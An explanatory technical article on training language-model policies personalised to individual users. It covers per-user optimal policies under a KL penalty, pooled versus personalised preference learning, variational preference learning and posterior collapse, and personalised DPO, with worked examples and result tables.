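# Training language model policies conditioned on individual users from personalised rewards

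## What does it mean to train a language model policy for each user?

Training a language model policy for each user means adjusting a language model so that its responses suit the person asking, rather than the average preferences of the people whose feedback trained it. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to fit chatbots to human preferences, which normally produces one model for all users.

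A language model assigns a probability to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Researchers who train models by reinforcement learning call this rule a *policy* and write it $\pi(y|x)$. They start from a *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which can already follow instructions but has had no training on preferences. In a personalised policy, the probabilities also depend on the user $u$.

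### How comparisons become a policy

RLHF starts with comparisons: a person reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952, supposes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its *reward*, and that the chance of picking the first response depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

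If two responses have equal scores, each is equally likely to be picked. A response that scores 1 higher than the other is picked about 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores 2 higher about 88 per cent. Nobody observes the scores, so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to estimate the score for any prompt and response. They set its parameters to make the recorded picks as probable as possible.

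Reinforcement learning then changes the policy. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective, which subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

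The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The penalty is included because a reward model is reliable only on text like its training data, and because without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

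### The best policy for one user

Now let the score depend on who is reading. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, define a personalised reward $r(x,y,u)$ and state the goal as a set of policies, one per user, each earning as much of its own user's reward as it can. Their statement leaves out the penalty. With the penalty back in, the problem has an exact solution:

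$$\pi_u(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x,u)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y,u)}{\beta}\right).$$

In words: take the reference probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows exponentially with this user's reward, and rescale so that they sum to one. The *normalising constant* $Z(x,u) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y,u)/\beta)$ does the rescaling. It is a sum over every text the model could write, which makes it very expensive to estimate, so developers approach $\pi_u$ by training instead of calculating it. (It cancels when one compares two responses, which is what lets direct preference optimisation do without a separate reward model.)

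Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula for a single shared reward, but the same derivation holds when the reward depends on the user. For a fixed prompt, the penalised objective of any policy $\pi$ equals $\beta \log Z(x,u) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_u)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and is zero only when $\pi$ is $\pi_u$. Using any other policy for the user therefore lowers the objective by exactly $\beta$ times that policy's KL divergence from $\pi_u$, the user's optimal policy.

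A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference, and as $\beta$ shrinks, probability concentrates on the user's top-scoring response. Because the reward enters only as $r/\beta$, doubling a user's rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that a binary comparison carries no direct information about the scale of rewards, so learned scales can differ widely between users. A user whose learned rewards have a larger scale then gets a more extreme policy than another user, even if both care equally. Adding a constant to all of a user's rewards for a prompt, however, doesn't change the policy, so a harsh grader and a lenient one with the same tastes get the same policy.

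The formula also limits what this kind of training can do, because it only reweights responses that the reference policy might already have written. With $\beta = 1$, a response that is a thousand times less likely than another under the reference policy needs a reward about 6.9 higher for the two to be equally likely after training.

### What goes wrong when training ignores the user

Standard RLHF drops $u$ and pools everyone's comparisons. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, call this an assumption of preference uniformity. They grant that it may be reasonable for factuality and safety, but object to using it where tastes differ, as with style.

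They also prove that a pooled reward model free to assign any scores learns to predict the vote share. If $k$ of $n$ people prefer the first of two responses, the best fit sets the gap $s$ between the two scores so that $\sigma(s) = k/n$.

Li and colleagues describe this as majority voting, though strictly the reward model only represents how preferences are split, and policy optimisation determines how strongly the majority's choice is favoured. If seven people in ten prefer the first response, the reward gap is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy reproduces the 70/30 split. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, it gives the first response more than 99.9 per cent of the probability, so it almost never chooses the response the other three people prefer.

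The pooled estimate is also less accurate for the minority than for the majority. It averages the two groups' preferences, weighted by group size, so its error for each group equals the other group's share of the population times the size of the disagreement. If 70% of users completely disagree with the other 30%, the estimate is off by 0.7 for the minority and 0.3 for the majority.

Li and colleagues tested this on a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. They randomly assigned each rater a preference for longer or shorter summaries and trained on the ten most active raters, seven of whom preferred longer ones. The pooled model correctly ranked 74.8 per cent of the majority's held-out pairs but only 25.1 per cent of the minority's, about half what random guessing would achieve. The two figures sum to about 100 because the groups have opposite preferences. Real users seldom disagree so completely,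 so the result is closer to a worst case than to an estimate of the usual harm.

The vote-share result covers one pair of responses at a time, but in practice one set of scores has to fit many overlapping pairs. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that pooled Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses by *Borda count*, the average probability with which a response beats the others. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward. The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot that may or may not mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. In a made-up case where 80 per cent of users are well off and lose 0.1 from the mention, while the rest gain 10, the mention raises average reward by 1.92 but loses four out of five comparisons.

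Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two rankings agree when users' deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across responses. In general, though, no method can recover average reward from anonymous comparisons alone. It is also unclear whether recovering it is desirable, since they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

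The gain from choosing separately for each user has a simple formula, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, prove in a paper on personalised software agents. For two candidate responses, let $z_u$ be the probability that user $u$ prefers the first. Choosing for each user, instead of once for all, raises the average chance of giving people what they prefer by

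$$\mathbb{E}_u\big|z_u - \tfrac12\big| - \big|\mathbb{E}_u[z_u] - \tfrac12\big|,$$

which is never negative. In the 70/30 case it comes to 0.3, the minority's share. Zhang and colleagues add that the gain increases with disagreement, but the kind of disagreement matters. Two users who prefer the first response with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 certainly differ, yet the gain is zero, because one choice suits both. The theorem also takes each $z_u$ as known, and learning it is most of the difficulty.

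### An example with two users and three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, equally likely under the reference policy, and let $\beta = 1$. User 1's rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1.5 and 0, and user 2's are 0, 1.5 and 2. A might be a terse answer, C an exhaustive one, and B something in between that both users like fairly well.

For user 1, the exponentials of the rewards are 7.39, 4.48 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 12.87, gives user 1's optimal policy. The two users' average rewards are 1, 1.5 and 1, and the same steps give the best single policy for those averages.

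| Policy | A | B | C | User 1's expected reward | User 2's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Optimum for user 1 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 1.67 | 0.68 |
| Optimum for user 2 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 1.67 |
| Optimum for the average reward | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1.23 | 1.23 |

The compromise policy barely improves on no preference training. User 1's personal policy moves further from the reference, so a larger penalty offsets part of its gain, but after subtracting the penalty user 1 still has 1.46 against 1.20. Misidentifying the user is worse than not personalising, since user 1 does far better with the untrained reference than with user 2's policy.

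A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons from these two users would only approximate their average reward. If both users contribute equally, B's fitted reward is about 0.40 higher than that of A and C, instead of 0.5 higher, and user 1's expected reward falls to 1.21.

### Three routes to a policy per user

The most literal route is to train a separate model for each user. Full fine-tuning means storing a complete copy of the network for every person, so researchers have looked for smaller additions. *Aplaud* (2026), a paper on predicting individuals' survey answers, describes one such scheme, One PEFT Per User (PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning). Each weight matrix becomes

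$$W_u = W_0 + s_1 AB + s_2 A_u B_u,$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix, $AB$ is a correction that all users share, $A_uB_u$ is the user's own, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are scaling factors. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 8, the user's part has 65,536 numbers, against nearly 17 million in the full matrix. Data are a harder constraint than storage here. Xie and colleagues note that one person's interactions are often too few to learn from, and that grouping similar users is a common remedy. Grouping brings back pooling, on a smaller scale.

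Alternatively, developers can train one model that takes a representation of the user as an extra input. Training maximises the average of all the users' penalised objectives. A network flexible enough to represent any function would reach every $\pi_u$ at once if the input captured all the relevant differences between users. In practice, the input may omit some of them. Two users with the same representation get the same policy, and the best such policy is the optimum for the average of their rewards, as in the last row of the table. The advantage of sharing a model is that what it learns from one user's comparisons can improve its policy for another.

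The remaining approach trains *experts*, which are policies that start from the same model and are each trained for one objective, such as brevity or friendliness. The system then combines them in proportions that suit the user, either by averaging their parameters into one model or by running them side by side and combining their next-token probabilities. (The rescaled geometric mean of the two personal optima above is again the compromise policy.) This approach assumes that a user's reward is a weighted sum of the chosen objectives. A new user needs only a new set of weights, but the system can't accommodate a preference that no combination of the objectives expresses.

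Some methods leave the model's parameters unchanged and personalise through the prompt, or through a reward model that steers generation. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) says the best technique depends on the available data, the computing budget and how much personalisation the application requires.

### What the policy receives about the user

A system that conditions one policy, or combines experts, needs the user in some form it can compute with. There are four common ones.

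| Input | What it is | Where it comes from | What a new user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User latent | A vector that stands for the user's preferences | A network infers it from the user's choices | A few comparisons |
| User embedding | A learned vector, or short run of vectors, filed under the user's identity | Training sets it along with the rest of the model | Nothing, but gets a generic embedding until further training |
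| Profile | A text, such as stated preferences, demographics or a summary of past choices | The user writes it, or the system compiles it | The text |
| Reward weights | Non-negative numbers, summing to one, over a list of objectives | The user sets them, or the system estimates them | The weights |

Designers can combine these. Li and colleagues give their model both an embedding and a profile, reasoning that people leave some preferences unstated and that their choices reveal the rest. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) analyses a method similar to reward weights, in which the model learns features from all users' data and each user has their own linear weights on those features. Nobody has to name the objectives in advance, but users would find it hard to set these weights by hand.

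All four inputs can describe a person's lasting tastes but miss what the person wants from a particular answer. *VIBE-Bench* (2026), a test of personalised models, formally separates a user's profile, which stays fixed across queries, from the preference that should guide the response, which can change with each query. A doctor may want technical detail about a drug interaction but a plain explanation of a mortgage. A policy given only the profile has to infer from the prompt which preference applies.

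## How is one policy trained to follow a learned user latent?

The system infers a user latent from a person's choices between pairs of responses, so the person doesn't have to describe their tastes or set any weights. The best-known method is variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024. VPL first trains a reward model to infer a latent $z$ from a user's choices and to score responses based on $z$. It then trains a policy to earn high scores for any value of $z$, so that the policy can serve a new user as soon as the system has inferred their $z$.

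### Inferring the latent

The training data come in sets $D_u$, each holding several comparisons by one person. VPL uses this grouping but doesn't require the person's identity. In the language version, a frozen language model turns each prompt-response pair into a vector, a small network merges the two vectors of each comparison, and an attention layer combines the comparisons. The output is the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over the user latent $z$, written $q(z|D_u)$. The variance represents uncertainty about the user, and it stays large when the set contains only comparisons on which all users agree, because these reveal little about the individual.

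The reward model takes a $z$ drawn from this distribution, together with the vector for a new response, and returns $r(x,y,z)$. The encoder and reward model train together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|D_u)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

averaged over users, where $y_w$ is the response the user picked and $y_l$ the one they rejected. The first term is the Bradley-Terry fit with $z$ added. The second penalises the encoder, with weight $\kappa$, for moving a user's distribution away from a *prior* $p(z)$, a Gaussian common to all users. Nobody tells the encoder what $z$ should mean. It separates users with different tastes only because that makes their picks easier to predict.

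### Training the policy

The policy $\pi(y|x,z)$ takes the latent as an extra input, and VPL trains it on what are in effect imaginary users. The algorithm draws $z$ from the prior and rewards the policy according to $r(x,y,z)$. For a language model with the usual penalty, the objective would be

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x,z)}\,r(x,y,z)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x,z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big].$$

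For each fixed $z$, the optimal policy has the same form as for a single user, and one network has to approximate this family of policies. A new user labels a few comparisons, the encoder infers their $z$, and the system runs the policy with that $z$ without updating any parameters.

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, use a method that requires more computation. They estimate how a new user weighs a shared set of preference directions, then run reinforcement learning again to train a separate policy for that user. They criticise VPL for needing a fixed number of comparisons from each user. That criticism seems right for the version Poddar and colleagues used for robot control, but in one of their language datasets the number of comparisons per user varied between two and eight.

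In Poddar and colleagues' experiments, the trained policies controlled simulated agents and learned from a fixed log of recorded movements. For each recording, the algorithm draws one user latent $z$, computes the reward of every step under it, and stores $z$ and the reward with the step. Implicit Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm for fixed datasets, then trains the policy on the relabelled log. A path to one corner of a maze may get a high reward under one latent and a low reward under another, so the policy must use $z$ to do well for every user.

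Drawing $z$ from the prior works only if real users' latents fall where the prior's samples fall. The $\kappa$ penalty encourages this, but Poddar and colleagues set $\kappa$ to zero in their main language experiments. If they had then trained a language model on draws from the prior, real users' latents might have been quite unlike those used in training. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives an alternative objective that draws $z$ from the training users' own distributions $q(z|D_u)$. This objective trains the policy on latents inferred from real choices, but it depends on the training users being varied enough to represent later ones.

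Developers also have to decide whether to sample $z$ for a new user or use the mean. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) reimplements VPL's reward model and sets the variance to zero during evaluation for consistency. In a policy, the same choice would stop behaviour from varying between conversations merely because of the encoder's uncertainty about the user.

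### Users whose rewards are larger

Learned reward scales can differ widely between users because comparisons barely constrain them. If a user always prefers A to B, a reward gap of 5 already gives A a 99.3 per cent probability of being chosen, and a gap of 50 fits the comparisons only slightly better.

If each user had a separate policy, differences in reward scale would only make some policies more extreme than others. In a shared policy, they can also make the network fit some users at the expense of the rest. Each update to the shared parameters sums contributions from many latents, and each contribution grows with the size of the rewards, so a user whose rewards are ten times larger has about ten times as much influence on the update.

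VPL's remedy replaces the raw reward with a probability. The algorithm draws a comparison set $C$ from the data, 1,000 states in the control experiments, and scores each state $s$ by the average probability that the user prefers it to a member of $C$:

$$\tilde r(s,z)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{s'\in C}\sigma\big(r(s,z)-r(s',z)\big).$$

This is again a Borda count, but for one latent instead of a pooled population, so it keeps the user's own ranking. All scores lie between 0 and 1. User 1 from the earlier example has rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0, and another user with the same ranking might have rewards of 20, 15 and 0. If the three responses also serve as the comparison set, the gap between the best and worst scores is 0.40 for the first user and 0.66 for the second, so a tenfold difference in scale shrinks to a factor of 1.7. Some difference should probably remain, since a user who picks almost at random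 may care less.

In the maze task, these probability scores gave a higher success rate than raw rewards or two other ways of rescaling them. Dividing each latent's rewards by their mean performed very badly, which isn't surprising because comparisons don't determine the mean, and it can be negative or close to zero. In the robot-arm task, dividing by the largest reward worked about as well as the probabilities.

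The same problem can arise in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If all the rewards in the group belong to one user, this removes the scale of that user's rewards. Zhang and colleagues show that pooling rewards from different users normalises each user's rewards with the wrong mean and standard deviation.

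Pooling the rewards of the two users above gives a mean of 6.4. All three of user 1's rewards fall below it, so an update discourages even that user's favourite response. In a plain policy-gradient update, using the wrong mean adds noise but leaves the expected update unchanged, because it shifts all of one user's scores equally. Using the wrong divisor does affect the expected update, and user 1's preferences still count a tenth as much as the other user's.

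Normalising within each group of like-minded users doesn't fully equalise their influence either. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) shows that when responses are scored pass or fail, a group with a pass rate of 90 or 10 per cent contributes a training signal only 0.6 times as strong as a group at 50 per cent. To correct this, the paper proposes normalising by the mean and standard deviation of each group's past rewards. But if a group's pass rate is steady, its past and present statistics are the same, so this imbalance would remain. Any benefit would then have to come from something else, such as reward levels that vary between prompts.

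### Which experiments trained a policy?

All the users in Poddar and colleagues' experiments were simulated, and only two of the six tasks involved training a policy.

| Task | Simulated users | What the researchers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | Prefer one of two goals, or one of ten | Reward model and policy |
| Robot arm moving a box | Prefer one of two places | Reward model and policy |
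| Household robot placing a bowl | Rank five places | Reward model; the robot picks the top-scoring place |
| Household robot tidying a kitchen | Sort objects by material or by function | Reward model; the robot picks the top-scoring place |
| Pets (sentences about animals) | Two types, who disagree about cats and dogs | Reward model only |
| UltraFeedback-P (responses to varied prompts) | Two or four types, each valuing one quality | Reward model only |

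In the maze, a policy trained on pooled rewards converged on a wrong goal, while the VPL policy did about as well as one with access to the true rewards. The VPL policy also reached individual goals when there were ten. Asking users about the most informative comparisons gave the same performance with half as many questions. These are good results for the policy step, but the policies were small networks, typically with two layers of 256 units, and success in these tasks meant reaching the right place.

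The language experiments measured how often the reward model ranked a pair as the user would. On Pets pairs on which the two user types disagree, accuracy with GPT-2 rose from 63.3 per cent for a pooled reward model to 100 per cent for VPL. On UltraFeedback-P with two types, one valuing helpfulness and the other honesty, it rose from 49.8 to 74.8 per cent with GPT-2 and from 47.2 to 76.4 per cent with Llama 2 7B. The pooled models score about 50 per cent here because the researchers kept only pairs on which the two types disagree. With four types the gain was smaller, from 53.5 to 61.5 per cent. Thus $z$ helped to predict users' choices, but the researchers did not test whether a language model given $z$ would write differently.

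### Posterior collapse

VPL's objective does not force the reward model to use $z$. In *posterior collapse*, the encoder returns the same distribution for every user and the reward model ignores $z$, so $r(x,y,z)$ reduces to $r(x,y)$. The optimal policy depends on $z$ only through the reward, so it still takes $z$ as an input but behaves the same for every user, like an ordinary policy trained on pooled preferences.

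Kim and Kim report this collapse in VPL and suggest two causes. First, noisy choices and complicated texts are hard to compress into one vector, so the reward model learns to make predictions without it. Second, the reward model also receives the full prompt and response, which may be enough to predict most choices. Once the reward model ignores $z$, the encoder can reduce its penalty to zero by matching the prior exactly. Kalra and colleagues also observed collapse in control tasks with long horizons and large state spaces.

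Kim and Kim test for collapse by creating an opposite of each user, swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every comparison. If $z$ carries the user's preferences, the encoder should distinguish the two. With Llama-3.2-3B on Pets it did, as the mean of $z$ changed sign and the variance stayed the same. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, neither changed, which indicates collapse. However, their accuracy table gives VPL 75.3 per cent on Pets with the larger model, well above the pooled model's 60.7, which is hard to reconcile with a reward model that ignores the latent entirely.

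Their method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), adds three things to VPL:

- A *guidance loss* pushes the encoder towards the pattern seen in the successful run. With means $\mu$ and $\mu'$ for a user and their opposite, and log-variances $\ell$ and $\ell'$, it adds $\tfrac12(1+\cos(\mu,\mu'))+\tfrac{\eta}{2}(1-\cos(\ell,\ell'))$, which is zero when the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances in the same one. The weight $\eta$ was 0.1.
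- A *flow*, a short chain of invertible transformations, bends the Gaussian into a more complicated distribution. The encoder produces an extra vector $c$ for the user and $c'$ for the opposite. The half-difference $(c-c')/2$ controls how far the flow shifts $z$, and the half-sum $(c+c')/2$ controls how much it stretches it.
- *Adaptive conditioning* uses $z$ to rescale and shift the vector for the response, where VPL simply joins the two vectors end to end.

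A useful latent must change when the choices reverse, but it doesn't strictly need to flip sign. Still, the combination prevented collapse at every penalty weight Kim and Kim tried. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly.

| Model | Method | Pets | UltraFeedback-P, two types | UltraFeedback-P, four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Pooled | 57.5 | 62.3 | 57.1 |
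| | VPL | 99.7 | 62.4 | 57.0 |
| | SPL | 100 | 63.3 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pooled | 60.7 | 62.6 | 57.4 |
| | VPL | 75.3 | 62.7 | 57.1 |
| | SPL | 100 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

SPL gains only about one percentage point over pooling on the two-type data, but between four and five points on the four-type data, where VPL collapsed with both models at all three penalty weights. These accuracies aren't comparable with those in the VPL paper. Kim and Kim used a much larger version of the data, which must include many pairs on which the types agree, since their pooled model reaches 62 per cent.

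A latent that avoids collapse isn't necessarily useful. Kim and Kim measure the share of the latent's components whose mean varies noticeably across users. For VPL with the smaller model on the two-type data, this share was 88 per cent at one penalty weight and zero at a weight ten times smaller, but accuracy was about the same as pooling in both cases (62.4 and 62.0 per cent).

Most of the gain seems to come from the flow. On the four-type data with the larger model, the flow and the guidance loss together reached 62.1 per cent, and adaptive conditioning added almost nothing. Conditioning helped mainly when the labels were noisy. When the researchers flipped a quarter of them, the smaller model scored 61.4 per cent with conditioning and 58.1 without. SPL also needs a fair number of comparisons per user. With only two to four instead of up to eight, its lead over pooling on the smaller model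 fell from 4.5 points to 1.2.

Kim and Kim didn't train any policies. Their results remove one reason a latent might give a policy nothing to follow, but they don't show that a policy would follow the better latent. Kalra and colleagues warn that accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. In their control experiments, they claim higher accuracy than VPL but only "competitive" performance from the resulting policies.

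### How the latent enters a language model

A robot policy can take $z$ as a few more numbers alongside its sensor readings. A language model takes a sequence of tokens, so its designers need another way in. The table compares three, for a model whose internal vectors have 4,096 components. (Embeddings looked up by user identity can enter in the same ways.)

| Method | What a small network makes from $z$ | Numbers produced |
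|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | Vectors placed before the prompt's own token vectors | 98,304 for 24 vectors |
| Scale-and-shift modulation | A multiplier and an offset for each component of a layer's output | 8,192 per layer |
| Adapter | Two thin matrices whose product corrects a weight matrix | 65,536 per matrix, at width 8 |

A soft prompt doesn't change the model's weights and influences the text only through attention, much as a written instruction would. Cho and Cheong (2026), in *Personality Latents*, use one to make a frozen Qwen2.5-3B write like a particular person. They train on people's own posts, with no preference rewards, and found that the network that produces the soft prompt can learn to produce the same generic prompt for everybody. This problem also applies to preference training, where a policy can ignore $z$ even when $z$ is informative. They address it with a margin loss,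 which requires a person's own latent to predict that person's text better than someone else's latent does.

Cho and Cheong also found that the encoder often does not produce the best latent for a new person. They improved its initial estimate with 60 gradient steps on the person's posts, changing only the 128 numbers in $z$, which took about 30 seconds. They had the model answer interview questions and used a classifier to predict personality types from the answers. The classifier's score (where 0.5 is chance) rose from 0.729 to 0.782, and it was 0.468 with another person's latent. Differences between methods were small on two other datasets. The same latents could also be used with Llama-3.1-8B after they trained a new input network for it, but the score fell to 0.592.

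Scale-and-shift modulation changes each component $h_j$ of a layer's output to $\gamma_j(z)h_j+\delta_j(z)$, so at every position in the text the latent can strengthen or suppress features the model already computes. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024) use this design in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* for a language model policy, which they train on preferences with a version of direct preference optimisation. Their encoder averages over a user's comparisons, so it accepts any number of them, and training used between none and six. They simulated users who value either helpfulness or honesty and tested whether the policy had raised the probability of the preferred response more than that of the rejected one. This is closer to a test of behaviour than a reward model's accuracy is, but it still scores existing responses instead of new text.

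An adapter is more flexible because it mixes features instead of only rescaling them. Giving each user a fixed adapter, as One PEFT Per User does, requires training for each person. The alternative is a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs the weights of another. Cho and Cheong cite a 2026 system that uses one to generate a user's adapter from a written profile, and a latent could replace the profile. But the extra flexibility doesn't add information about the user. If $z$ has 128 components, those 128 numbers still determine everything the adapter does differently for one person.

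## How does personalised direct preference optimisation train the policy without a separate reward model?

VPL trains a reward model and then a policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues devised for a single reward shared by all users, trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The formula that gives the optimal policy for a reward can be rearranged to give the reward for which a policy is optimal, up to a constant for each prompt. Developers can therefore adjust the policy until the reward it implies fits the recorded choices. Li and colleagues extended DPO to individual users as personalised DPO (P-DPO).

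### Deriving the loss

Taking logarithms of the formula for user $u$'s optimal policy and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y,u)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_u(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x,u).$$

The first term takes little computation, because a language model computes the log-probability of a response as a sum over its tokens. The second term contains the normalising constant, which requires too much computation.

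The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. When user $u$ picks $y_w$ over $y_l$ as a response to the same prompt, both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x,u)$, so subtraction removes it:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x,u)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_u(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_u(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

This works only if the two responses are compared for the same prompt and the same user. A comparison such as "user 1 likes A more than user 2 likes B" would leave $\beta\log Z(x,u_1)-\beta\log Z(x,u_2)$ in the formula, so DPO can't train on it.

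Training replaces the unknown $\pi_u$ with a network $\pi(y|x,u)$ and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w,u)-\hat r(x,y_l,u)\big)\big],\qquad \hat r(x,y,u)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with the *implicit reward* $\hat r$ in place of the reward model's output. For user 1 from the earlier example, the optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, while the reference policy gives each a third. With $\beta=1$, the implicit rewards are 0.54, 0.04 and −1.46. The true rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0 are each 1.46 higher, so the gaps between them are the same.

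Each training step raises the log-probability of the picked response and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l,u)-\hat r(x,y_w,u))$. This weight starts at a half, then approaches one for pairs the policy ranks badly wrong and zero for pairs it already ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weight. If two users disagree about a pair, ordinary DPO raises each response's probability for one user and lowers it for the other. A policy conditioned on the user receives these opposing updates under different inputs, so it can satisfy both users.

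The match between rewards and policies is exact only for a *tabular* policy, which has a separate adjustable probability for every response to every prompt. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that real networks can express only some rewards. If none of these rewards fits the users' choices, DPO learns a compromise that depends partly on which pairs happen to be in the data. DPO also can't use other kinds of reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this DPO's main downside, since policy-gradient methods accept any reward, including an automatic check that an answer is correct.

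### Known and unknown users

In P-DPO, the policy's input starts with a user embedding, usually ten learned vectors, which acts as a soft prompt. Any text about the user, such as demographics or stated preferences, comes next, followed by the actual prompt. Training adjusts the embeddings and the language model together.

To train the generic embedding, which stands in for anyone outside the training data, Li and colleagues add a second term to the loss. Write $t$ for the user's text, $i$ for their identifier and 0 for the identifier of an unknown user. The full objective is

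$$\begin{aligned}\min_\pi\;-\mathbb{E}\Big[\;&\alpha\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x,t,i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x,t,i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big)\\+\;(1-&\alpha)\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x,t,0)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x,t,0)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big)\Big].\end{aligned}$$

The loss counts each comparison twice, once with the embedding of the user who made it and once as if an unknown user had made it. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between these two terms, and the main experiments use 0.5. The reference policy receives no information about the user, so the loss measures every user's policy against the same starting point.

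The second term pools every user's comparisons, so a new user gets roughly the policy that ordinary DPO would produce, including its bias towards the majority. Li and colleagues regard this as the best a system can do when it knows nothing about a user. If a new user supplies a text, the policy is conditioned on the generic embedding and that text. But P-DPO has no encoder like VPL's, so a new user who labels a few comparisons gets no benefit from them until the developer trains an embedding for that user.

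The loss works with other descriptions of the user. Kobalczyk and colleagues use it with a latent variable, *POPI* (2025) uses it with a written summary of the user's preferences, and other systems use it with the user's past choices in the prompt.

### Two ways to build the embeddings

Li and colleagues try two designs, which make different assumptions about how users resemble one another.

- In the *individual-offset* model, user $i$'s embedding is $e_i=e_0+o_i$, where $e_0$ is the generic embedding and $o_i$ is the user's own offset. The shared part can hold what most people want, such as accuracy, so the offset has to encode only the differences.
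- In the *cluster-based* model, all users share $K$ component embeddings $V_1,\dots,V_K$, and user $i$'s embedding is the weighted sum $\sum_k w_{ik}V_k$. Each user has only $K$ numbers of their own.

The name "cluster-based" is slightly misleading, because users are mixtures of components and form separate clusters only if each has all their weight on one component. The design should suit large populations with few comparisons per person, since many users' data shape each component. It works less well for someone whose preferences aren't a mixture of the shared components.

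### Long and short summaries

The first experiment uses the Reddit summaries described earlier, with seven simulated workers who always prefer the longer summary and three who always prefer the shorter. The model is a six-billion-parameter GPT-J already trained to summarise. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs in which the preferred summary had a higher implicit reward than the other.

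| Training | Majority | Minority | All ten workers' pairs | New workers' pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 74.8 | 25.1 | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| P-DPO, individual offsets | 89.3 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 55.3 |
| P-DPO, five components | 89.2 | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 |
| P-DPO, two components | 82.3 | 51.2 | 72.8 | 55.0 |
| Offsets, one vector instead of ten | 85.9 | 94.2 | 88.8 | 54.9 |
| Offsets, without the shared $e_0$ | 87.1 | 92.0 | 88.9 | 54.8 |
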